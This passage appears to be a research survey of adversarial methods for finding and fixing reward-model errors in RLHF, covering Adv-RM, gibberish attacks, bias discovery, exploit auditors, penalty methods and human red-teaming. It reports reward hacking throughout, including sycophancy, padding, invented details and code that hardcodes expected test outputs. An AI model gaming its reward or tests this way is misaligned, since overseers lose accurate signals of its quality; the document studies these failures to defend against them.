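Bukharin and colleagues warn that the adversarial responses may fool language model judges too. That could explain why Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, which is also based on Llama. Llama 405B's inconsistent verdicts also counted as failed attacks. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes accepted too many attacks. For example, it accepted 56% of TextFooler's attacks on the Skywork model, while people accepted 20%. The human figures for the Nemotron models are based on only 50 pairs, so they are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

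The attacks transferred weakly for the Skywork model and not at all between the two Nemotron models. This suggests that developers have to repeat the search for each reward model. But the method partly guarantees the lack of transfer, because the adversary attacking the 340-billion-parameter model learned to write responses to which the 70-billion-parameter model gives low scores.

Every part of the method contributed in the simulated experiment. Without the filter, strict success on training prompts fell from 93% to 73%. Giving the two reward models equal weight reduced it to 16%, and removing the score threshold reduced it to zero.

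### What retraining did for RLHF

Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether correcting the weaknesses these attacks exposed leads to a better policy. They used RLOO to train 8-billion-parameter policies against reward models of the same size, first with simulated labels and then with human comparisons from the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. They did not retrain the three large reward models they had attacked.

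In the simulated runs, repeated with three random seeds, ordinary RLHF peaked at about 50 steps and then declined. Training with the Adv-RM reward model helped mainly by preventing this decline. The policies reached only a slightly higher best gold score, but they showed little reward hacking afterwards and avoided most of the growth in response length. Adv-RM did at least as well as using an ensemble's mean score or that mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, even though the researchers tuned the multiple.

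With human comparisons, Adv-RM kept the policy better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as ordinary RLHF did. Using three judges (DeepSeek-R1, Llama 405B and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model) makes this result less dependent on any one of them, but Llama 405B had failed to confirm most attacks involving gibberish, and no people rated the trained policies. RRM, which adds comparisons with responses taken from other prompts, was a strong competitor. Adv-RM's training was more stable, but developers could use both methods together.

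Accuracy on RewardBench rose only slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. Scores on the hard chat questions rose from 61.2% to 64.0%, while those on ordinary chat fell from 97.2% to 96.1%. The researchers had used RewardBench to choose checkpoints, so it was not an independent test. Still, it would be hard to predict from a 0.7-point difference that one reward model will support stable training for much longer than the other.

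The improvement took three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF, which used 224 hours on A100 processors (32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy). Each adversarial round requires training another adversary and another reward model, so two rounds brought the total to 672 hours. Bukharin and colleagues did not compare this with spending the extra 448 hours on a larger reward model or on fresh comparisons from the current policy.

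### What the unlabelled pairs assume

Adv-RM has the main weakness of ensembles. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a bad response when every reward model rates that response highly. For example, if both reward models overrate padding and give a padded answer 3 points each, the adversary receives −27 at λ = 10, so it learns to avoid the responses that would reveal the shared mistake. The risk was greater in the simulation, where both models learned from the same comparisons, than in the attack on the Skywork model, where the second model came from another developer.

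The method also assumes that the ordinary response is better than the adversarial one, but the adversary's reward is just as high when the second reward model is wrong. Suppose the second model scores short answers too low, and the target rightly gives a short, correct answer a high score. The adversary will find such answers, and Adv-RM will mark them as rejected. Retraining then passes the second model's bias on to the target. Unlike random labelling errors, these would all shift the target's scores in the same direction.

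The human evaluation gives some idea of how common wrong labels might be. Annotators did not confirm 17% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 21% of those on the 340-billion-parameter one. These figures include pairs that the annotators considered equally good. Having people label even a sample of the pairs would reveal a one-sided error, but it would reduce the method's cost advantage.

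Another difficulty is that the adversarial responses are not very diverse. Results were best with about 1,000 added pairs, and adding more made the trained policy worse. The researchers suspect that the reward model overfits to the similar examples. Reinforcement learning contributes to the lack of diversity because it reinforces a trick that works and does little to make the adversary explore others. A second round helped because the retrained reward model no longer rewarded the first trick, but further rounds brought minimal gains.

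The attack's failure after two rounds is limited evidence of robustness, because it shows only that this adversary, starting from this policy and guided by this second model, finds no more responses that fool the reward model. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) note in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that Bukharin's team did not test the retrained models against standard attacks.

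### Searching without a second reward model

Several later methods judge whether a response is good or bad using evidence other than a second reward model. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, July 2025) introduced REFORM, which relies on the model that writes the response. To find good responses that the reward model underrates, REFORM starts with a policy trained on the human preferences. At each step, it considers the policy's most probable next tokens and picks one that gives the text so far a low reward, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, it uses a policy trained on comparisons with swapped labels and picks tokens that give a high reward.

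REFORM also searches for underrated responses, whereas Adv-RM looks only for overrated ones. A policy avoids responses that its reward model underrates, so these errors limit improvement even if they never cause visible reward hacking. REFORM's labels may be wrong, because they depend on the assumption that a good policy still writes good answers when the search keeps choosing low-scoring words. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check whether the altered responses were still good or bad as intended, and suggested that developers could ask people to label them.

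They applied the search to the 5% of training comparisons with the lowest loss, reasoning that these influence the reward model most, and kept only the variants that reversed the reward model's ranking. Altering both responses in a comparison can give two new pairs, and the training set for one dataset grew by 10%, from 42,537 comparisons to 46,790, whereas RRM needed 340,296. The retrained reward models were generally more robust than ordinary or RRM-trained ones to padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words, but slightly less robust to harmful words in capitals. Accuracy on unaltered comparisons fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. With 512 test comparisons for each, drops of that size could be due to chance.

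Pathmanathan and Huang did train policies. Gemini rated responses from best-of-16, PPO and DPO about as fluent as those obtained with the original reward model, and slightly less harmful. However, the PPO runs stopped early, and best-of-16 has a KL divergence of only about 1.8 nats from the base policy. These tests show that the retrained reward model doesn't make responses worse under moderate optimisation, but they don't show whether it delays the point at which quality starts to fall.

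Tasks with reference solutions provide a more reliable check. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained reward models that judge each step of a mathematical solution. A generator alters correct steps, and the reward model classifies each result as correct or incorrect. The generator gains a point if its step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, gets nothing if the reward model catches the error, and loses a point if the step is still correct. An automatic comparison with the reference solution determines whether the altered step is correct.

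The two models take turns learning, with five updates each. Half of the reward model's training examples are correct steps, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model does not forget old errors. Using the reward model to guide other language models through problems raised their accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the best competing reward model. Juneja and colleagues did not train a policy against it. Their check also has no direct equivalent for open-ended writing, which has no reference solution to compare with.

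### Gibberish and biases described in words

Another way to be sure that a response is bad is to make it meaningless. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary with GRPO and no KL penalty. Their method, TOMPA, uses a fixed table to replace every token the adversary writes with another, which turns fluent text into nonsense. The reward model scores the nonsense, and the adversary learns which original tokens lead to high scores. It needs only those scores, not a second reward model or access to the target's internals.

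The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. It gave GPT-5's answers an average of 17.5 points. With a random table, the adversary's nonsense averaged −18.2 before training and 43.8 afterwards, and all 800 test responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Sequences of random tokens averaged −3.4, so text does not score highly just because it is unfamiliar. In a version with a different table, responses cut to 1,792 tokens averaged only about 7 points, and the score jumped above 30 at the full 2,048 tokens.

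Such responses are easy to label correctly but may be less useful for RLHF, because a policy that starts out writing fluent text and is trained with a KL penalty is very unlikely to produce thousands of tokens of such nonsense. The result does show how wrong a reward model can be even when it ranks ordinary responses well. Zhang and colleagues suggest using their examples for adversarial training but did not test a retrained reward model or a policy.

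A different approach is to describe the reward model's weaknesses in words. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (February 2026) had a language model look at responses with their scores and suggest features that might raise the score. Other language models rewrote responses to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model favoured it and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not. The search ran for several rounds, keeping the most promising features and generating variations on them.

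The target was again the leading Skywork model. Of 17 candidate biases, 10 passed a final test on new prompts. The model often preferred answers with three spaces between words. When users asked about events that had never happened, adding false details to answers raised their scores by an average of 2.5 points, while Claude preferred the answers with those details only 16% of the time.

The invented details are more worrying for RLHF because a policy can easily write them. Wang and colleagues caution that a policy may never learn some of the biases, since the responses involved can be very unlikely under the reference policy. They did not train a policy to test this.

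*RewardExplainer* (2026) also uses the descriptions to correct reward models. From 50 pairs of responses, it identified six suspicious patterns, including needless elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Fine-tuning on data built around these patterns improved three reward models on two benchmarks of bias and reward hacking, while largely preserving their general accuracy. These gains were measured on benchmarks, not in policy training.

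### Whether corrections last as optimisation continues

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these ideas by training policies. Its method, ARA, trains a Hacker to exploit a fixed reward model and an Auditor to recognise the exploits. The Auditor takes as input the activations in the layer just before the reward model's output, where good responses and exploits may differ even if their scores are the same.

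To choose examples of exploits, Beigi and colleagues compare each Hacker response with a human comparison for the same prompt. They calculate

suspicion = (1 − C) · G

Here G is the difference in score between the Hacker's response and the preferred one, divided by the difference between the preferred response and the rejected one. C measures how closely two changes inside the reward model match, the change from the rejected response to the Hacker's and the change from the rejected response to the preferred one. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker responses score 1, 2 and 4, G is 2. With C = 0.25, the suspicion is 1.5.

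During policy training, the reward is r · A², or r · A³ for coding, where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. In one test, this estimate averaged 0.89 for good responses and 0.21 for exploits with similar rewards. Squaring these gives about 0.79 and 0.04, so the exploits lose nearly all of their reward. Multiplying works only if rewards are positive, because an exploit scored −2 would rise to about −0.09. Since Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, developers have to choose one before using this rule.

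The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B policies trained with PPO. Sycophancy is how often the policy gave in when a user disputed a correct answer. Code gaming is how often it cheated on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected test outputs into the program.

| Method | Sycophancy | Average length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
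| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Ensemble mean | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker's data | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Adv-RM reduced all three problems but was only slightly better than averaging an ensemble. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to biases that its two reward models shared because they learned from the same data. Retraining on the Hacker's responses worked better, which supports that explanation, since the Hacker does not rely on disagreement between reward models. But Adv-RM kept the policy more helpful than the retrained model did, with a helpfulness score of 72.8 compared with 70.4. The ensemble scored 66.9 and ARA scored 78.6. Adv-RM was a baseline in a paper about a competing method, so it may not have had the best settings.

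According to Beigi and colleagues, ARA beats retraining because a policy can eventually find a way around a reward model corrected only once, while the Auditor checks every response. But a retrained reward model also scores every response, and the Auditor also stays fixed during policy training. A more likely reason is that the Auditor was trained specifically to separate exploits from good answers, whereas the retrained reward model has to fit that distinction into a single score along with everything else it has learned. Beigi and colleagues also checked the Auditor's good examples against task-specific measures of correctness, which developers may not have for other tasks.

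ARA can still miss mistakes that come from the human comparisons. If labellers chose longer answers too often, extra length is part of the difference between preferred and rejected responses, so C is high and suspicion is low. Corrections also transferred unevenly between problems. In a separate set of runs, an Auditor trained on sycophancy cut average length from 347 to 178 tokens but reduced code gaming only from 61% to 48%.

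The methods described so far train or prompt a separate model to search for failures, but these may differ from the ones the policy later finds. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look at the policy's own responses during training. Their method, Dynalize, has a language model examine 32 recent responses every five steps and list undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A smaller language model then checks every new response against the list, and each match lowers the reward by half a point. Dynalize removes a penalty when the policy stops triggering it.

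Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on clinical counselling and on creative writing, and measured quality with a separate benchmark for each task. With the reward model alone, the counselling score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the writing score peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. With Dynalize, the counselling score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, and the writing score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. Both scores still fell slightly by the end, but each finished above the peak reached with the reward model alone. Adv-RM had mostly prevented a decline, while Dynalize also raised the peak noticeably.

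The habits that spread without penalties were often harmless in a single response. By the end of training, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. An adversary that looks for one terrible response would not find these habits, because the fault appears only across many responses. Comparisons between two answers would not easily correct them either.

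Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the behaviours that Dynalize had discovered, much as Adv-RM does with its adversary's responses. Policies trained on the new reward model still hacked it, and adding Dynalize again gave better results. Adv-RM's two rounds of retraining kept training stable for longer, so the two findings are compatible if retraining delays reward hacking without ending it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes APO, a more continuous alternative in which the policy and the reward model take turns training against each other. According to the survey, even this may fail if both settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

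## Adversarial comparisons built by rules or collected from people

Training an adversary takes a lot of computation, and the responses it finds tend to be similar. Developers can also build hard comparisons by applying simple rules to existing text, or collect them from people. Some of these methods target the current reward model's errors, while others only make the training data more varied. A method is of the first kind if a different reward model would have led to different comparisons. Choosing the misspellings that most raise the reward model's score meets this condition, but misspelling random words doesn't, because the resulting text doesn't depend on the model.

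### Responses borrowed from other prompts

If 80% of the preferred responses in a dataset are the longer ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words and ignoring the prompt. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) discourages this by adding responses written for other prompts. It shuffles the dataset twice, so each prompt has its own two responses and four borrowed ones. Each of the prompt's own responses beats each borrowed one, which gives eight new comparisons, and any two borrowed responses tie, which gives six more. For a request for a pancake recipe, even the rejected recipe beats a long, well-formatted essay on the French Revolution, and the essay ties with a short poem written for another prompt.

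These rules produce the same comparisons for every reward model, and most of the comparisons are easy. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model first and ran it on half of the new comparisons. They kept those where its predicted probability differed from the assigned label (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie) by at least 0.2, so that the added data targets that model's errors. About a third passed this filter, and the training set grew from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million.

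The labels require no human annotation, but they are reliable only if the rejected response is still acceptable. In safety data, the rejected response may explain how to do something dangerous, and the rule would rank it above a harmless refusal borrowed from another prompt.

Liu and colleagues use a causal model of the labels to argue that the extra comparisons remove the influence of features unrelated to the prompt, such as length. The rules don't guarantee this. A reward model could satisfy all 14 new comparisons by giving every off-topic response the same low score, and still rank on-topic responses by length. A policy normally writes on-topic responses, so it would still be rewarded for longer answers.

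The method reduced the preference for length. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on hard chat questions rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The researchers also used both reward models for best-of-n sampling and to choose responses for DPO training. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, before and after the benchmark's statistical correction for length.

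| Use of the reward model | Ordinary, raw | RRM, raw | Ordinary, corrected | RRM, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 50.1% | 53.2% | 36.9% | 47.7% |
| Best of 64 | 57.6% | 63.0% | 40.5% | 62.8% |
| DPO | 41.1% | 43.3% | 33.5% | 52.5% |

Going from 8 to 64 samples (about 1.2 to 3.2 nats) raised the corrected win rate by 15 points with RRM but by less than 4 with the ordinary reward model. RRM therefore gained much more quality from additional selection, at least at this modest level of optimisation. The DPO gain shrinks to about two points without the length correction, so it is less impressive than it looks. ODIN, a method that only separates length from quality, reached a corrected win rate of 48.3%. The tied comparisons contributed little, since the win rate was still 51.7% without them.

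For a cleaner test, Liu and colleagues planted a flaw in the training data by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses. They then added the phrase to a random subset of the policy's samples. RRM selected those samples less often than the ordinary reward model did.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to generate comparisons that make finer distinctions than on-topic versus off-topic. Some comparisons differ in one aspect of quality, such as factual accuracy, while others are ties that differ mainly in surface features. The method depends on the language model to identify what counts as quality, but it does not need a list of the surface features a reward model might exploit.

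### Rewriting text without changing its meaning

A reward model should rank two responses the same way after someone rewords both. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this in *reWordBench* with 28 kinds of change to the prompts and responses in RewardBench. Some only added quotation marks or spaces around punctuation, while others introduced typos, paraphrased the text, or translated it into Spanish and back.

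All ten leading reward models the researchers tested lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance. Among the seven that output a score, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. In the benchmark's mathematics problems, the correct solution always puts the final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. When one of the changes swapped these formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%.

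Wu and colleagues chose these changes without looking at any reward model's scores, so the changes test variety and do not target known errors. They expect changes tailored to one reward model to do more damage.

To make a reward model more robust, they had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each training response and added a term to the loss:

α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

Here ỹ is the paraphrase of y, and they set α to 10. The table compares this reward model with an ordinary one.

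| Test set | Original text, ordinary | Original text, paraphrase-trained | Altered text, ordinary | Altered text, paraphrase-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues report that the training roughly halved the accuracy lost on hard chat questions when the text was altered, from 16.6 points to 8.7. More than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original text. Accuracy on altered text, which matters more here, rose by three to four points on three of the test sets and fell on safety, a subject the training data did not cover. The benefit extended beyond paraphrases to the other changes. Using the paraphrases as ordinary extra training examples helped less than penalising the difference in scores.

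The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses. A Llama 3 judge preferred the robust model's choices in up to 59% of cases. They also fine-tuned a policy on the selected responses and again found an improvement, but they did not optimise far enough to see whether quality eventually fell.

### Searching for edits that raise the score

Tamber and colleagues, from the University of Waterloo, attacked reward models with methods developed for other text-scoring models, including those in search engines. They took a response that should lose and edited it until it outscored the preferred response or they reached 512 steps. At each step, they kept 16 versions and tried 16 edits to each.

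The researchers used three kinds of edit. The simplest inserted, deleted or swapped characters and words at random. The second, HotFlip, used the reward model's gradients to propose replacement tokens, so it required access to the model's internals. The third took plausible replacements from a language model trained to fill in missing words, which left the text fairly readable. In a separate test, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a preferred response and counted a success if the score rose.

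They trained reward models to resist random edits, HotFlip and inserted sentences by adding this penalty:

w · max(0, r(x, ỹ) − r(x, y))²

where ỹ is the altered text and w sets the strength of the training. If the original scores 2 and the altered text scores 3, the penalty is w. If the altered text scores 1, there is no penalty. Even random edits therefore affect training only where the current reward model makes a mistake.

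Another method, projected gradient descent (PGD), slightly shifts the numbers that represent each token in the direction that most increases the loss, then also trains the reward model on the shifted version. The researchers tried paraphrase training like that of Wu and colleagues too, but their combined method used everything except paraphrases. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against reward models with 3 billion parameters.

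| Training | Random edits | HotFlip | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Random edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

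Training on either random edits or HotFlip, which both leave garbled text, partly protected against the other. Neither kind of training did much against inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences almost eliminated that weakness and helped somewhat against the other attacks. No method stopped the plausible word swaps, although the combined training raised the average number of steps those attacks needed from 49 to 83. This gap is worrying for RLHF because a policy writes fluent text.

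The results also depend on how long the attacker searches. In a test on a search model, adversarial training cut the success rate of random edits from 72% to 9%. When the attacker ran a larger search, the same training cut the success rate only from nearly 100% to 78%. Failed attacks, such as those on the Adv-RM reward models after two rounds, may simply have been too weak.

Wu and colleagues found that paraphrase training carried over to other changes, whereas Tamber and colleagues found that it did little. These findings can both be right, because Wu's team applied a fixed set of changes, while Tamber's team searched thousands of edits for the ones that worked. A reward model can be more robust to typical edits and still have many weak spots that a search can find. The training may also have differed in strength, since Wu's team gave the paraphrase term a weight of 10 and Tamber's team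 a weight of about 0.001, though the two losses are on different scales.

### Policies trained on the more robust reward models

Tamber and colleagues next trained policies based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against three reward models of the same size. One reward model had ordinary training, and the other two had combined adversarial training, one at medium strength and one at high strength. Policies tended to drift furthest from the reference policy under the ordinary reward model and least under the high-strength one. Gemini 3 Flash compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, judging each pair in both orders. The table shows how the policies from the adversarially trained reward models did against those from the ordinary one.

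| KL coefficient | Training strength | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Medium | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| 0.01 | High | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| 0.02 | Medium | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| 0.02 | High | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

All four differences are statistically significant but small, between 0.07 and 0.10 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Medium and high strength did not differ significantly. Medium won slightly more often with the lower KL coefficient, and high won slightly more often with the higher one. Extra training against synthetic edits seems to have brought little further benefit beyond a certain point. The high-strength reward model was barely more accurate than the ordinary one on benchmarks and had a slightly higher loss on held-out comparisons, yet the policy trained with it was better.

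The results give some evidence against the idea that adversarial training reduces drift by acting like a stronger KL penalty. Policies trained with the ordinary reward model had an average advantage over the original Llama model of 0.29 at a KL coefficient of 0.01 and 0.21 at 0.02. With the adversarially trained reward models, the advantages at the same coefficients were 0.34 and 0.32. Strengthening the KL penalty therefore did not reproduce the gain, but two coefficients are too few to rule out the explanation.

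The experiment may not have reached overoptimisation. In the same figures, the weaker penalty gave the better result with every reward model, which suggests that the policies could still have benefited from moving further. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of a modest improvement in quality than of a delay in the eventual decline. It also tested only the combined method, so it does not show which kind of training helped the policy.

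Some developers of leading reward models have relied on large amounts of data instead. Skywork trained its Reward-V2 models on 26 million comparisons and, as far as Tamber and colleagues know, used no adversarial training. Random edits succeeded against 86% of targets for the 1-billion-parameter version, 57% for the 3-billion version and 84% for the 8-billion version, so the large dataset alone did not make these models robust. The 3-billion version was about as hard to attack as Tamber and colleagues' own model of that size with combined training, which had learned from far fewer comparisons, though the two tests may have used different prompts. The 8-billion version later gave high scores to gibberish and to responses with invented details.

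### Asking people where an ensemble disagrees

Another way to target a reward model's errors is to ask people to label the comparisons it is most uncertain about. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

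*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives this measure of disagreement as p · (1 − p), where p is the share of reward models that favour the first clip. With three models, the measure is zero if they agree and 2/9 if they split two to one. It therefore doesn't distinguish small disagreements from large ones.

When Christiano and colleagues replaced this rule with random choice, performance improved on some tasks. They call the rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would improve the reward model. Later results in simulated environments are also mixed. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), choosing by disagreement helped on some robot tasks and made no difference on others. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a modest gain from asking about the most uncertain pairs, but random choice achieved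 most of the same performance, and clip length mattered more. Gleave and Irving likewise found no significant benefit from choosing by disagreement on summaries.

The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. When Christiano's team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the table tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

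Disagreement may also pick out prompts that are just difficult. Afrin and Shihab designed an experiment to separate disagreement from difficulty. Each round selects the prompts on which several judges disagree most about the policy's responses, then trains the policy on comparisons labelled by the judges' average score. A control group of prompts is chosen without regard to disagreement but has the same distribution of average scores. The experiment tests how to choose prompts and does not address how to repair the judges.

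### Relabelling the policy's own responses

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, used uncertainty to select responses from the policy itself. Their method, UGDA, trains a policy with PPO on the average score of three LoRA reward models and saves every response. It keeps the half on which the three scores vary most, and then the half of those with the most influence, meaning that training on them would change the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on held-out examples of good responses.

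GPT-4 then rates the remaining quarter from 1 to 5. To convert these ratings into reward scores, UGDA divides the scores a reward model has already given into fifths. A rating of 1 becomes the score one fifth of the way up, and a rating of 5 becomes the highest score. UGDA retrains the reward models on these targets, then trains the policy again. The conversion corrects the order of the responses but keeps the old scale. If an exploit produced the highest score, that inflated score becomes the target for every response rated 5.

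A 13-billion-parameter reward model scored the resulting 7-billion-parameter policies. On helpfulness prompts, ordinary PPO with a 2-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.62, no better than the policy before reinforcement learning. Relabelling a random quarter of the responses raised this to 0.64, and UGDA reached 0.83. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, PPO scored 0.64, random relabelling 0.61 and UGDA 0.91. UGDA also scored higher than PPO when the researchers swapped 20% of the original preference labels, with 0.75 against 0.51 for the smaller reward model.

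The researchers also tested uncertainty and influence separately, and each selected less useful responses than the two together. Uncertainty still helped more here than in most of the active-learning experiments. A likely reason is that the candidates came from an optimised policy. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement was almost unrelated to the quality of ordinary responses but strongly related to the quality of adversarial ones, and an optimised policy's responses probably fall in between.

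UGDA used GPT-4 both to rate the training responses and to judge some of the final comparisons. This could bias those comparisons in UGDA's favour, but the 13-billion-parameter judge provides a separate check. Human ratings matched GPT-4's for 84% to 90% of the responses compared. UGDA retrains the policy only once, so the study does not show whether the retrained policy would find new errors later.

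### Crowdworkers as adversaries

People can also find failures directly. For the Anthropic dataset that many later studies used, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke a language model into harmful replies, for example by asking for help planning a bank robbery. At each turn of the conversation, the crowdworker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. The project collected about 44,000 of these comparisons, along with a larger set on helpfulness.

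The crowdworkers were attacking the language model, not the reward model. A comparison that is adversarial for the language model can be easy for the reward model if it already gives the harmful reply a low score. The data mainly added variety to the reward model's training by covering requests that ordinary users seldom make.

This coverage was essential because reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Larger reward models could learn both from a mixture of the two kinds of data. Policies trained on the mixture were much harder to provoke into harmful replies than those trained on helpfulness alone. The reward models also gave lower scores to harmful replies in *Bot Adversarial Dialogues*, a separate dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, so some of what they had learned carried over to other attackers and language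 models.

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers choose the more harmful reply, so the data held few good answers to sensitive messages, and the early policy habitually recommended therapy. During reinforcement learning, the policy's harmlessness scores reached the top of the range in the training data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within their range. Using more helpfulness prompts partly corrected this evasiveness. Bai and colleagues advise others to have people choose the better reply, but in their early trials this confused crowdworkers who were trying to provoke harm and led to labelling errors.

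*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) used human adversaries to find failures in a classifier meant to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt, then used those failures as training data. This is closer to attacking a reward model, since the people were looking for mistakes in the scoring model itself.

The study remains indirect evidence about RLHF. A classifier that filters finished text only has to put each continuation on the right side of a threshold, whereas a reward model must also rank good responses against one another. A policy in training can also try far more responses than people can, and every small gain in score affects its later outputs. All four of the study's classifiers also rejected some harmless text, such as a sentence about a cracked mirror that followed a passage about a cut face. As with ensembles, training several versions did not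 remove every shared mistake. A reward model with this fault would teach a policy to avoid harmless sentences in stories that mention an injury.

### Fresh comparisons from newer policies

Bai and colleagues also tested whether replies from newer policies make better training data. Over about five weeks, they retrained the reward model and policy roughly once a week and had crowdworkers compare the latest policies' replies. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies more alike, so they used several versions of the policy at once to keep the data varied.

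They then trained two reward models on the same number of helpfulness comparisons. One used about 44,000 comparisons of the earliest model's replies. The other used a mixture of about 15,000 of these, 15,000 from best-of-n sampling and 15,000 from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture when all other settings were identical.

This is stronger evidence than most of the adversarial studies offer, because people judged the final policies and the amount of data was the same. However, Bai and colleagues believe their crowdworkers improved over the project, so the later comparisons may have had better labels as well as more relevant responses.

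Fresh comparisons concentrate on the policy's current responses, including some that the reward model overrates. However, they do not target the reward model's errors, and many may be easy or nearly tied. On held-out data, the final reward model was right on 74% of comparisons from the earliest model but only 67% of those from the weekly policies, because good replies are harder to tell apart.

The experiment also provides little evidence about combining the two approaches. The weekly data contained no attempts to provoke harm, and about 95% of the adversarial comparisons came from the earliest model. Crowdworkers therefore had almost no chance to look for weaknesses that reinforcement learning had introduced.

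### Wrong labels among hard comparisons

Looking for comparisons that the reward model gets wrong also turns up comparisons that people labelled wrongly. Suppose the reward model is right 90% of the time, 5% of the labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent. In 1,000 comparisons, the reward model will disagree with the label 140 times. The reward model is wrong in 95 of these, and the label is wrong in the other 45. Selecting the disagreements therefore raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to 32%. If a quarter of all labels were wrong, wrong labels would make up 75% of the disagreements.

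These labels also have an unusually strong effect on training. If a reward model correctly scores one response three points above the other, a correct label gives a loss of 0.05 and a wrong label gives 3.05.

Human labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons. Some errors were also systematic. For example, crowdworkers often preferred replies that contained web links, even when the links did not work. In three test comparisons, the reward model confidently but wrongly gave a higher score to an impressive but misleading answer than to an honest admission of ignorance. More labels from people who don't check the facts could reinforce that mistake.

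Rules avoid inconsistent labelling, but a bad rule produces the same error every time. Getting a second opinion on only the disagreements would catch many human errors with moderate extra work. In the first example, 14% of the comparisons would need rechecking.
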